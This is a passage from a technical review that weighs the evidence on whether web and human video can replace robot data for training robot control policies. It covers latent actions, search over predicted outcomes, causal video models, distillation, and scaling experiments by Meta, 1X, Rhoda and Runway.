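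On a real arm, LAPA scored 34% after pre-training on 220,000 clips of people handling objects, and 21% without that pre-training. OpenVLA, a VLA pre-trained on robot data with real commands, scored 31%. Each model had 54 trials, so LAPA's lead over OpenVLA is fewer than two trials and its gain from human video is about seven. A simulated block-pushing test better shows the value of the codes. With 1,000 labelled demonstrations, success was 16% without pre-training, 62% with codes and 77% with real commands. The codes gave about three quarters of the benefit of real commands, although the videos came from the same simulator.

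The codes record any visible change, including camera movement, which is a particular concern for first-person video. They are also coarse. In a pick-up test, LAPA reached the object more often than OpenVLA (83% against 67%) but completed the task less often, mostly because it closed the gripper too early. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey, identifies another weakness, which is that a model trained to predict codes must adapt to different outputs when its output layer is changed.

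Newer methods address some of this. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) feeds latent actions directly into the network that outputs commands. *ReLAP* (2026) trains latent actions over sequences in which each prediction builds on the previous one. But according to *LAFP* (2026), studies consistently find that labelling about 10% of the data with real actions markedly improves the resulting policy.

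### Searching over predicted outcomes

A world model can also compare actions before the robot takes any of them. Meta's V-JEPA 2 controls robots this way, and Cosmos Policy can do so as an option. Cosmos Policy generates eight candidate action chunks. Because single predictions are unreliable, it predicts the scene after each chunk three times and estimates the value of each predicted scene five times, which makes 120 estimates in all. The robot then executes the chunk with the highest value.

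Search requires a model to predict failures as well as successes, so successful demonstrations alone are poor training for it. After training only on demonstrations, Cosmos Policy could predict that the gripper would keep hold of a zip bag's slider when it was about to lose it. The developers collected 648 recordings of policies at work, including failures, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on them. Search then raised the average score on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points.

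The model is trained first on web video, then on demonstrations, and then on the robot's own attempts. The main source of error is how the model predicts outcomes. Since the search picks the candidate action with the highest estimate, it tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model overrates. The search is also slow, taking 4.9 seconds on eight NVIDIA H100 processors to choose two seconds of movement.

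### Why control favours causal models

Most video generators produce a whole clip at once, computing each frame from all the others, including later ones. A robot, however, receives its images in order. Suppose the model has generated a clip of a hand moving a cup, and halfway through, the real cup slides. The real image cannot simply replace the generated one, because the earlier frames also depended on later ones, so the model has to start a new clip. Li and colleagues add that a model that keeps no record of previous clips can lose track of a long task.

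A causal model calculates each frame only from earlier ones. LingBot-VA 2.0, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in July 2026, repeats two predictions at each step t:

p(zₜ₊₁ | z₀…zₜ, a₀…aₜ₋₁) × p(aₜ | z₀…zₜ₊₁, a₀…aₜ₋₁)

These are the same forecast and inverse dynamics as before, except that both now also use the earlier latent frames, z, and actions, a. Once the camera supplies the real image, the model replaces its forecast with that image and starts the next step from it. The model also stores its intermediate results for past frames so it doesn't have to recalculate them. In practice, it generates a couple of latent frames together as a chunk, so it is causal from chunk to chunk.

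The first LingBot-VA started from Wan2.2, a video generator that produces whole clips, and became causal during training on about 16,000 hours of robot data. Zhang and colleagues argue that this conversion relies on scarce robot data and may erase some of what the model learned from the web. They trained LingBot-VA 2.0 from scratch as a causal model on web images and video, increasing the share of robot data and first-person human video as training went on. The model also learns latent actions, so unlabelled web video can help train its action predictions.

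On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, LingBot-VA 2.0 succeeded in 93.6% of trials and its predecessor in 92.2%. The difference is small, and the new version also has a different autoencoder and architecture and more data, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether causal pre-training from scratch helps.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model trained to predict only the next chunk can achieve a low loss largely by copying, because neighbouring chunks look so similar. When they added small networks that predict up to three further chunks during training, a model reached in 20,000 steps a success rate that otherwise took 45,000. Copying may be good enough for predicting video over a fraction of a second, which qualifies the premise that a model cannot predict video well without learning how things move.

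### Keeping up with the robot

LingBot-VA 2.0 outputs 32 actions per chunk. At 50 commands a second, the rate of π0.5, a chunk lasts 0.64 seconds. Without special optimisation, the model needs 0.927 seconds to compute one. If the robot waited for each chunk, it would move for 0.64 seconds out of every 1.57, or 41% of the time. If the model computes the next chunk while the robot executes the current one, the pauses disappear once the computation takes less than 0.64 seconds.

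Zhang and colleagues sped up the model in four steps. The last column of the table divides 32 actions by the computing time.

| Cumulative change | Computing time per chunk | Highest command rate without pauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 927 ms | 35 per second |
| Fewer denoising steps | 466 ms | 69 per second |
| Compiled code and lower numerical precision | 369 ms | 87 per second |
| Faster processing of past frames | 272 ms | 118 per second |
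| Less software overhead | 142 ms | 225 per second |

Reducing the denoising steps is already enough for 50 commands a second. At 225 commands a second, the robot can still react to new images only about seven times a second, because only a new chunk of commands can take account of a new image and the model can't compute chunks any faster than that.

At 50 commands a second, the robot can take much longer to react. If a cup slips just after the robot starts a chunk of commands, and the model has already begun computing the next chunk, that next chunk won't account for the slip. The robot starts responding only in the chunk after that, 1.28 seconds after the cup slipped. Shorter chunks would reduce the delay, but they require faster computation.

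Another difficulty with computing ahead is that the images from the current chunk do not exist yet. The model could use its own earlier forecast of them, but Li and colleagues found that it then tends to continue the forecast smoothly and ignore the real images, until the robot drifts off course. Both versions of LingBot-VA therefore start from the latest real image, predict the result of the commands in progress, and compute the next chunk from that prediction. Real images replace the prediction when they arrive.

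Cosmos Policy does not compute the next actions while its two-armed robot is moving, so the robot pauses for 0.95 seconds between two-second chunks of movement. In the simulated kitchens, using one denoising step instead of five cut its computing time from 0.61 to 0.16 seconds, while success fell only from 67.1% to 66.4%. LingBot-VA stops denoising its video a little over halfway through and still gets usable actions. If a rough forecast is enough, a robot may not need to generate video at run time.

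### Distilling the video model into a smaller policy

In *W2A*, Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2026) use a video model only during training. They use distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the output or internal features of a large teacher. The teacher is Cosmos-Predict2, which they first adapt to video of the target tasks. They record its features halfway through the network and halfway through denoising. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, then compresses each feature from 2,048 numbers to 482 while keeping about 99% of the variation.

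The student is a small action model that they train from scratch on demonstrations, with this loss:

L = F + λ · mean[w(τ) · (1 − cos(f, g))]

F is the flow-matching loss, with a chunk of actions in place of video latents. The vector g is one of the teacher's compressed features at a particular place and time in the video, and f is the matching feature that an extra network extracts from the student. When f and g point in the same direction, their cosine similarity, cos(f, g), is 1 and the penalty is zero. The weight w(τ) is largest at τ = 0.5, the noise level at which the researchers recorded the teacher's features, and λ sets the overall strength of the distillation.

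After training, the researchers discard both the teacher and the readout network. The remaining policy takes 55 milliseconds per prediction on one NVIDIA A100 processor, and mimic-video takes about 21 times as long. The real robot executes 15 actions a second and completes eight of the 16 predicted actions before the policy predicts again. Those eight actions last 0.53 seconds, about ten times as long as it takes to compute a prediction.

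W2A succeeded in 95.9% of trials on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, compared with 84.4% for the same action model without distillation. Replacing the teacher's features with random targets reduced success to 69.2%, so the gain did not come just from adding a second loss. Using features of future frames from an ordinary image network gave 87.8%, which suggests that the video model contributes more than information about future frames.

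The researchers also tested whether the student's features contain information about the future. They froze the student and trained a linear model to predict, from its features, where the gripper and object would appear ten steps later. The average error was 13 pixels with distillation and 24 without.

It is unclear how much of this came from web video, because the teacher had also trained on video from the benchmark. The student's action network can benefit from web video only through the teacher's features. It also cannot generate forecasts, so it cannot search over predicted outcomes. Zhang, Mu and colleagues warn that without the video model's capacity, the policy may cope less well with unfamiliar object behaviour and large changes of scene, where web video should help most.

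## Demonstrations with little or no robot data

The most direct evidence that web video transfers to robot control would be a robot that does an unfamiliar task well after very little robot training. Several systems come close, but "no robot data" usually means only that nobody teleoperated the robot through the tested task. *CASTER* (2026), which describes a tabletop arm guided by a frozen video generator, similarly uses "zero-shot" to mean no demonstrations of the task and no further practice in the real world. A system can meet that definition after training on thousands of hours of other robot recordings, so the total amount of training data matters as much as the success rate.

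### V-JEPA 2

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a Meta model that they trained on more than a million hours of internet video, mostly from YouTube, and a million still images. They hid patches of each clip and had the model predict the features of those patches from the rest:

L = ‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, and m gives the positions of the hidden patches. The bars denote the sum of absolute errors over those patches. E and P are the encoder and predictor of a JEPA, and E has up to a billion parameters. The target encoder Ē is not trained directly on the loss. Its weights are a slowly moving average of E's earlier weights, which helps keep E from giving every image the same features.

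None of this involves actions. For control, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on just under 62 hours of DROID, a public collection of recordings of Franka arms teleoperated by people. The recordings include seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the team used the change in these numbers between frames as the action. The second predictor learned to predict the next frame's features from the current features and this action. The team calls the video "unlabeled" because they ignored the task names and kept failed attempts, but the training still relied on the recorded gripper data.

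A person sets a task by giving the robot a photograph of the desired result. The software draws 800 candidate movements at random, predicts the image features that would result from each, and measures how far they are from the photograph's features. It then draws new candidates around the ten best, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot makes the movement the search settles on, which is at most about 13 centimetres, and starts again from a new image. Each action takes 16 seconds to compute on one graphics card.

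The tests took place in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, with ten trials per task in each. The comparison policy was Octo. Its developers had pre-trained it on more than a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues fine-tuned it on all of DROID.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
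| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 placed the cup in 16 of 20 attempts and Octo in 3, a gap too large to be chance. But web video may not explain the whole gap, because V-JEPA 2 searches over possible outcomes while Octo imitates demonstrations. V-JEPA 2 also had help with planning the pick-and-place tasks. It received three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the software switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. One placement takes 18 steps and about five minutes of computing.

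Assran and colleagues also tried Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator pre-trained on 20 million hours of video, after fine-tuning it on DROID. It needed four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. This favours LeCun's view that models should predict features, although the two models also differ in size, training video and thoroughness of search. Cosmos was pre-trained on about twenty times as much video, so more hours of video do not guarantee better robot control.

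The model has to infer the direction of the robot's axes from the image, and it gets this wrong when the camera moves. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. They also note that prediction errors accumulate over longer plans and that photographs are an awkward way to tell a household robot what to do.

*JEPA-VLA* (2026) tests the value of the features more directly by comparing the same VLA with and without them. Adding the features raised success by 7.4% on the LIBERO benchmark. On a real task, putting a bowl on a plate, the version with the features did better even with a fifth of the robot recordings. This result is evidence that features learned from video can reduce the amount of robot data needed, at least on one simple task.

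### A successor with a hundred times more robot data

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), Meta's next step, kept V-JEPA 2's design but trained the action predictor on 6,692 hours of recordings from 12 kinds of robot, some of them simulated. V-JEPA 2 used 1/108 as much robot data. The largest predictor has eight billion parameters, up from 300 million in V-JEPA 2.

The robot now receives only one photograph of the final result and has to find the intermediate steps itself. The largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials. π0.5, which received text instructions, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53%. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because DROID consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks and rarely uses the word "lift". This also qualifies the result for V-JEPA 2, which was tested in new laboratories but had many examples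 of picking and placing in its robot data.

They also fitted a curve to the error in the predicted features:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the computing power used in training, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. E is now the error that would remain with unlimited computing power. A curve fitted to models of up to two billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger models. The models' errors were already close to E, and Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress probably requires a larger and more varied set of robot data.

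That conclusion is a weaker argument against video than it looks, because they froze the video-trained encoder and never tested whether more video would lower the floor. There is a hint that a better encoder might lower it. Larger predictors did not improve predictably with the original V-JEPA 2 encoder, but they did with the updated version, V-JEPA 2.1.

### The 1X World Model

The robot maker 1X (2026) controls its home humanoid, NEO, with a video generator. A press release from 1X (2026) promises that NEO can "turn any request into an AI capability on demand". The underlying data budget is more modest than that of most VLAs, but it isn't zero:

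- a video model with 14 billion parameters, pre-trained on web video
- 900 hours of first-person human video
- 70 hours of NEO recordings, almost all of picking and placing, to show the video model what NEO looks like and how it moves
- 400 hours of robot recordings for an inverse dynamics model, including random play and movements with no purpose

If the two sets of robot recordings don't overlap, that makes 470 hours, over seven times as much as V-JEPA 2 used.

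A user types a request, and the video model generates a five-second video of NEO carrying it out, starting from the current camera image. This takes 11 seconds on several processors. The inverse dynamics model then takes another second to compare frames eight apart, infer the actions between them and average its estimates into a smooth movement. Like UniPi, NEO carries out the whole plan without checking the camera again.

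1X ran each of eight tasks 30 times. NEO had some success at six of them, including ironing a shirt and scrubbing a dish, which don't resemble the picking and placing in its 70 hours of robot data. It scored zero on the other two, drawing a smiley face and pouring cereal, according to the company's chart. In a separate test, NEO pulled a tissue from its box in 30% of attempts, and in 45% when 1X generated eight videos and used the best one. Some failures therefore came from bad videos. Others came from poor depth perception. In those cases, the hand in the video reached the object, but NEO's hand stopped short or went too far.

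The company also trained versions without the first-person human video and without detailed captions. All versions did about equally well at grabbing a bag of chips, the one familiar task in this comparison. Only the version with both ever succeeded at scrubbing a dish. Human reviewers also accepted more of the generated videos of new tasks when the model had trained on human video, but not more of the videos of familiar tasks. This suggests that human video helps most where robot data is missing. However, the evaluation was not blind. Every version also kept its web pre-training, so the comparison doesn't show what general web video contributed.

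1X argues that its method works partly because of NEO's body. NEO has two arms and human-like hands, and gives way on contact somewhat as a person does, so a movement that works for a person in a video should often work for NEO. One of Levine's readers made a similar point about five-fingered hands. The resemblance would explain why NEO could do some two-handed tasks that were absent from its robot data. If 1X is right, a factory arm with a two-fingered gripper would benefit less from the same video, but 1X did not test one.

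### VERA and the separate inverse dynamics model

*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) presents VERA, a policy that keeps actions out of the video model. Each robot has its own inverse dynamics model, which doesn't need retraining when developers replace the video model. In principle, the robot's own undirected movements are enough to train the inverse dynamics model.

For the real-arm test, the researchers trained the video planner further on video from 39,816 successful DROID recordings, although the abstract describes leaving it "as-is". They trained the arm's inverse dynamics model on the actions from DROID, which people had produced by teleoperation. They used undirected movement only in simulation, for instance by adding 401 recordings of a robot hand moving at random to 2,126 recordings of the hand turning a cube.

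The inverse dynamics model is the main technical contribution. For every pixel p in an image, it predicts a small matrix J(p), which says how far that pixel will move for each unit of each command. Standard software measures how far the pixels move between two frames of the video plan, v(p), and VERA chooses the command a that best explains the motion:

a* = argmin Σₚ ‖J(p)a − v(p)‖² + λ‖a‖²

The last term discourages needlessly large commands. Suppose turning a joint by one degree moves the fingertip four pixels in the image and the wrist two. If the fingertip moves eight pixels in the plan and the wrist four, the joint should turn about two degrees.

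This structure helped greatly with complicated bodies. In simulation, the researchers kept the same video planner and compared VERA's inverse dynamics model with one that predicts the command directly from two frames, as in UniPi. VERA's model raised the success rate from 74% to 93% when pushing a block in two dimensions, from 0% to 94% with a seven-joint arm, and from 0% to 70% with the 16-joint hand. A weak result from an older video-based system may therefore come from poor translation into commands rather than a poor forecast.

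On the real arm, VERA completed 60% of simple instructions such as "pick up B", compared with 90% for DreamZero, a WAM from NVIDIA, and 30% for π0.5. All three had trained on DROID. In VERA's failed trials, the generated video consistently showed the task done correctly, but the arm did not follow it accurately enough. VERA did substantially better than the other two when the instructions required reasoning, such as pressing the button that matches the colour of a wrench. DreamZero and π0.5 often went for the wrong object. The researchers suggest that training a video model to output actions makes it lose some of what it learned from video.

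They also measured how pre-training affected the video model. After training on robot video, a model that started from random weights had a prediction error of 0.40, while one that started from a web-trained generator had an error of 0.13. Some of these runs stopped early, and a lower prediction error does not guarantee that a robot will perform better. Still, the large gap suggests that web video helps a model forecast what a robot will do.

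VERA also cannot plan forces. When a gripper squeezes a rigid bottle harder, no pixel moves, so v(p) is zero everywhere and the best command is to do nothing.

### Doing without recorded actions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used no recorded robot actions in *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*, the source of VERA's video planner. Their model generates a video of a human hand doing the task. Hand-tracking software reconstructs the hand in three dimensions, a second program matches its fingers to the robot's, and ordinary geometry gives the arm's joint angles.

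Chen and colleagues adapted a web-trained video generator using 1.4 million clips. About three quarters of the clips show teleoperated robots, so the generator did learn from robots, but the motor commands were left out. With a humanoid's five-fingered hand, the method succeeded in 34 of 60 trials across eight tasks, including opening a door and scooping coffee beans. With a simple gripper, it succeeded in 14 of 40 trials, compared with 5 for π0 and none for OpenVLA. With unfamiliar objects and scenes, it succeeded in 13 of 40 trials, compared with 1 for π0. These success rates are low, but they are the best sign so far that a robot can act on video without learning from motor commands.

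*IRIS* (2026) pre-trains an inverse dynamics model on a robot's random exploration. But a robot that moves at random will rarely open a drawer. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) uses a video planner to guide the exploration, so that the agent practises the kinds of movement its plans will require.

### What a demonstration can prove

| System | Video without robots | Robot recordings | What was new in the test |
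|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours | 62 hours, teleoperated | Laboratories, objects |
| 1X World Model | Web pre-training, then 900 hours of first-person video | 70 hours for the video model, 400 for inverse dynamics | Tasks, objects |
| VERA, real arm | Web pre-training, then human clips | 39,816 teleoperated recordings, plus earlier robot clips | Scene, camera positions, instructions |
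| Large Video Planner | Web pre-training, then about 335,000 human clips | About 1.15 million clips, without actions | Tasks, objects, scenes |

NEO's dish-scrubbing is good evidence that robots can learn skills from human video, because the robot data didn't include the skill and NEO lost it when 1X removed the human video and the detailed captions. One such case is enough to refute the claim that robots can learn skills only from other robots. But all four systems learned from robot recordings in some form, so none of them shows that video can replace robot data.

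These demonstrations also don't show that video is a better use of resources than robot data. *HOST* (2026) comes closest to comparing the two. Its robot copies a new task from a single human video, without further training, and succeeds 62% of the time on average, which is better than fine-tuning on 50 robot demonstrations per task. But this compares only the resources needed to add one skill to an existing model, and leaves out those needed to build a model that can learn from one video.

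1X could compare human video with teleoperation fairly by spending the same amount on each. At the Chinese prices quoted earlier, 900 hours of first-person video would cost 90,000 to 270,000 yuan, enough to buy 90 to 540 hours of teleoperation. 1X could train a second NEO with those hours in place of the human video and give both robots the same unfamiliar tasks. If the first NEO still did better, human video would be the better buy at that scale. Testing general web video this way would be harder, because the second robot would need a model trained without any.

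## Experiments that scale general web video

A more direct test is to pre-train several models on different amounts of web video, give them all the same robot data, and compare how well they control a robot. If nothing else differs, any gain must come from the video. Such experiments are rare because each amount of video needs its own pre-training run and robot trials. Two companies, Rhoda AI and Runway, published such studies in September 2026. Academic researchers had already run more limited versions, with mixed results.

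### Image encoders, 2022 to 2024

The early studies used video to train only a policy's image encoder. Researchers usually froze the encoder and trained a small network on demonstrations to turn its features into commands. They compared the video-trained encoders with encoders trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and with encoders trained from scratch on the robot's own images.

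Nair and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, pre-trained an encoder E on the first-person videos of Ego4D. One part of its loss concerns the order of events:

L = −log [ s(now, soon) / (s(now, soon) + s(now, later) + s(now, other)) ], where s(a, b) = exp(−‖E(a) − E(b)‖)

R3M trains an image encoder by comparing four video frames. Three of them, "now", "soon" and "later", come from one clip, and "other" comes from a different clip. The loss falls as the features of "now" move closer to those of "soon" than to those of "later" or "other", so the features should change steadily as a hand approaches a cup. Two more terms in the loss tie the features to captions and keep most of them close to zero. In 12 simulated tasks, R3M raised success by more than 20% over training from scratch and by more than 10% over leading image encoders of the time. With the same frozen encoder, a real arm learned tasks in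 a cluttered flat from 20 demonstrations.

*Where Are We in the Search for an Artificial Visual Cortex for Embodied Intelligence?* (Majumdar et al., 2023) scaled up pre-training with VC-1, an encoder that learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images from ImageNet and from more than 4,000 hours of first-person video. VC-1 performed better on average across 17 tasks than all earlier encoders, but it was not the best at every task. Larger and more varied training data also improved average performance but did not help on every task.

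In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen and colleagues (2022) tested training from scratch more fairly by training a small network with data augmentation, which alters the training images slightly to keep the network from memorising them. In simulation and on a real robot, this network performed about as well as policies with frozen pre-trained encoders, including R3M. They attributed this result to the difference between the pre-training images and the robot's images, and found that fine-tuning the encoder reduced the problem.

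*An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training* (Dasari et al., 2023) compared sources of images. ImageNet and two collections of YouTube clips, Kinetics and 100 Days of Hands, did surprisingly well, and the kind of image mattered more than the number. Common simulated benchmarks also predicted performance on real robots poorly, which casts some doubt on R3M's gains in simulation.

These results count against the idea that any large stock of video will improve any robot. They are weaker evidence about current video models, because R3M and VC-1 process one image at a time and a frozen encoder doesn't predict what happens next. A WAM starts from a network that already predicts movement, and developers often fine-tune all of it. Fine-tuning helped in Hansen and colleagues' tests. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (2024), a survey, recommended a similar move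 towards large models that learn both policies and dynamics from the full range of internet video.

### Rhoda's Direct Video-Action model

Rhoda introduced its Direct Video-Action model in March 2026. The Robot Report says it recasts robot policies as video generation. The model predicts video of what should happen next, and the robot carries out the movement in that video. The model is causal and, unlike UniPi and NEO, keeps using new camera images while the robot works.

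According to RoboPapers, Rhoda's base model learned from "hundreds of years" of video. Three hundred years would be about 2.6 million hours, more than 600 times as much as VC-1 used. Rhoda needs 10 or 20 hours of robot data for a new task. These figures alone don't show that the web video reduced the amount of robot data needed, since nobody knows how many hours the same model would need without it.

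Rhoda's September study varied the pre-training. The company tested seven checkpoints (saved copies of a model) on one industrial task. The checkpoints covered four model sizes and four amounts of training compute. Rhoda used one measure for the video and another for the robot.

The measure for the video, DINO Fréchet distance, shows how closely a set of generated frames resembles a set of real ones. DINO is an image encoder that Meta trained without labels, and it turns each frame into features. The real frames' features have a mean m and a covariance matrix C, which describes how the features vary together. The generated frames have m′ and C′. The usual formula is:

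F = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first term compares the average frames, and the second compares how the frames vary. A lower distance is better. With only one feature, the formula becomes (m − m′)² + (s − s′)², where m and m′ are means and s and s′ are standard deviations. If the real frames have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the generated frames have 2.3 and 0.6, the distance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

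The formula compares whole sets of frames, so it is only a rough guide to whether a forecast is useful for control. Playing every generated video backwards, or swapping the forecasts for two scenes, would leave the distance unchanged, although a robot that followed the wrong forecast would fail. A gripper that stops a centimetre short of a handle would hardly alter the features.

The at-speed completion rate deals with this by measuring the robot itself, counting an attempt only if the robot finishes the task at working speed. A robot that packs every box correctly but takes three times as long as the job allows would have a success rate of 100% and an at-speed rate of zero. Slow computation also lowers the rate. A larger model may forecast video better but take longer for each forecast, so its at-speed rate could fall.

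If the checkpoints with lower distances also complete more attempts at speed, then better video prediction is associated with better control on this task. But with only seven checkpoints, the correlation between the two measures would have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. The checkpoints also cover fewer than half of the 16 possible combinations of four sizes and four amounts of compute.

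More compute can also go toward a larger model or repeated passes over the same video, rather than more web video. Training a transformer takes roughly 6 × N × D compute, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. Doubling compute at a fixed model size doubles the video processed, including any repeats, while doubling model size at fixed compute halves it. A gain from a larger model therefore shows the value of size, and isolating the value of more training on video requires comparing models of the same size.

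Testing on a single industrial task also limits what can be learned about web video. Factory work repeats similar movements with similar parts, so a few hours of recordings can cover much of it. Human video helped NEO mainly with unfamiliar tasks, and if web video works the same way, a test on one familiar task will understate its value. A gain on such a task would be useful to Rhoda's customers, but it would be little evidence of how well the robot would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

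### Runway's comparison of web and robot video

In *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), Runway, a company known for its video generators, compared web video with robot video by pre-training models on 10, 100 or 1,000 hours of one or the other. It then fine-tuned each model and measured the final placement error, the distance between where the robot put an object and where it should have put it.

| Pre-training video | Error with 10 hours | Error with 1,000 hours | Reduction |
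|---|---|---|---|
| Web video | About 18.2 cm | 16.1 cm | 2.1 cm |
| Teleoperated robot video | About 18.6 cm | 16.0 cm | 2.6 cm |

Runway printed only the values for 1,000 hours. *Runway Praxis-1* (박, 2026), an analysis on the PyTorch Korea forum, estimated the other values from the graph.

Runway labels both curves "from scratch". As 박 points out, the announcement doesn't explain the phrase, but it probably means that each model started from random weights rather than from one of Runway's generators. If so, the models trained on robot video had no earlier web pre-training, unlike those in 1X's tests.

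Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (November 2026) presents the research as showing that web video "matches teleoperated robot video as pretraining data". The two errors are almost identical, but the experiment is too imprecise to establish that the two kinds of video are equally good.

Runway's error bars show one standard error over 93 evaluation pairs, which 박 puts at about 1.1 cm for web video. If the standard error for robot video is similar and the evaluations are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.6 cm. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 3 cm in each direction, so web video could be up to 3 cm worse or better than robot video. A 3 cm gap would be larger than the whole benefit of training on 100 times as much video.

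The trend is uncertain for the same reason. The improvement of 2.1 cm from more web video has an interval from about −1 to 5 cm, so it could be due to chance. Runway correctly warns that differences smaller than an error bar are not significant, but a difference slightly larger than a bar may not be significant either, because under the same assumptions it would have to reach about 3 cm. The announcement doesn't define the 93 pairs. If they were matched, for instance if every policy faced the same starting positions, these intervals would be narrower.

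To show that two methods are equally good, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then test whether the true difference is smaller. If Runway chose 1 cm, then with results this variable it would need about 1,900 independent evaluations of each policy for an 80% chance of confirming equality, assuming the two really were equal. A comparison with 93 evaluations could easily miss a small difference.

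The comparison also seems to leave out the motor commands, which are much of what makes robot data valuable. The graph counts hours of "pretraining video" in both cases, which suggests that Runway used only the video from the teleoperated recordings. In LAPA's block-pushing test, pre-training on real commands worked clearly better than pre-training on latent actions. Runway's experiment probably compares video of robots with video of people and other things, whereas a developer who buys teleoperation data also gets the commands.

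All the errors are large. A cup that lands 16 cm from the centre of a box 30 cm wide has missed the box. According to 박, Runway does not state which robot it used, what the robot had to place, or how much robot data it used for fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether 16 cm reflects a difficult task or a weak policy. The graph also has no result for a model without video pre-training, so nobody can tell how much the first 10 hours contributed.

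The test's 1,000 hours is a small amount of web video, a quarter of what VC-1 used in 2023 and less than a thousandth of what V-JEPA 2 used. Robot companies already record more than 1,000 hours by teleoperation, so the test does not cover the amounts that only web video can supply.

Runway argues that the amount of general video a model can train on becomes the bottleneck for a capable policy. Its own results offer modest support, with the error for web video falling by about 1 cm for each tenfold increase in hours. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 307 million hours of video, which is about five and a half tenfold increases beyond 1,000 hours. If the trend continued unchanged, training on all of it would still leave an error of about 10 cm. Larger models or more robot data could change the trend, and three data points are too few to extend it with any confidence. Still, these results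 are not evidence that more web video alone would make this policy precise.

If an hour of video did prove as useful as an hour of teleoperation, the result would matter a great deal, because 1,000 hours of teleoperation data cost 500,000 to one million yuan at the Chinese selling prices quoted earlier.

### Robot data on top of web video

Two other results suggest that web video and robot data are not interchangeable. *OpenWAM*, a Stanford framework for building world action models, starts from a five-billion-parameter version of the video generator Wan2.2. The Stanford team trained the generator further on more than 10,000 hours of robot video. After this training, the success rate of a policy that predicts video first and actions second rose from 68.4% to 97.8% on the long tasks in the LIBERO benchmark.

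The failure rate thus fell from 31.6% to 2.2%, which suggests that robot video taught the model something web video had not. However, the team also made the model causal at this stage, which may explain some of the gain. The benchmark was also simulated, whereas Runway does not identify its robot.

In a closer comparison, NVIDIA trained two policies on DROID with the same recipe, data and compute. One started from its base Cosmos 3 model, and the other from a version also trained on actions from several domains. On RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, the first policy succeeded 28.1% of the time and the second 36.8%. NVIDIA credits the model's architecture for the improvement. The extra action training is the more natural explanation, because by NVIDIA's description that is how the two starting points differed.

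The NVIDIA result also gives reason to doubt that robot video alone is a fair substitute for full robot recordings, because the gain came from earlier training with actions. Runway's comparison of two kinds of video probably did not include actions. Both results fit the view that robot data supplements web video, but neither measures the effect of putting the same effort into more web video instead.

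### Praxis-1 on partners' robots

The released version of Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters, many more than a test with 1,000 hours of video would need. It predicts video and actions together, as Cosmos Policy does. Runway describes it as a mixture of experts, a design that saves computation by passing each input through only some parts of the network. Developers can download the weights and adapt the model to their own robot, cameras and tasks. They can retrain all of it or use LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

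Three companies tried Runway's model before its release. Noble Machines used it on a legged humanoid, Standard Bots on a six-axis industrial arm, and Ultra on a two-armed warehouse robot. Runway says a single checkpoint adapted to the different robots with light fine-tuning.

Noble Machines has the most specific results. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026) reports that Noble Machines' humanoid learned from half an hour of examples to pick up wooden planks one at a time and put them in a container. It succeeded in all 15 attempts. It then cleared a disorderly pile of unfamiliar planks in 6 of 10 attempts.

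The 95% Wilson interval is 80% to 100% for the single planks and 31% to 83% for the pile. The single-plank result is impressive for half an hour of data. The pile result is harder to interpret, partly because the sample is so small and partly because lifting one plank can shift the others, so the robot has to respond to contacts that its examples may not contain. O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, doubts for a similar reason that the case is settled, and asks whether such models will work when unexpected contact makes the visual prediction wrong.

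Le Fil Robotique adds that the pile test comes from one partner, is a pilot rather than a commercial deployment, and lacks cycle times. A warehouse would need to know how long each plank took. Runway's announcements offer videos but no success rates for the Standard Bots and Ultra robots, or for a demonstration in which one policy moves from a studio to a home kitchen without retraining.

The plank trial also doesn't show what the web video contributed. Praxis-1 had learned to output actions before it reached Noble Machines, so its earlier robot training may have made the task easier. A fair control would give the same half hour of examples to a policy of similar size with the same earlier robot data but no web video. If that policy also picked up 15 planks out of 15, the test would be too easy to distinguish the two. The pile task, with more attempts, would be a better test.

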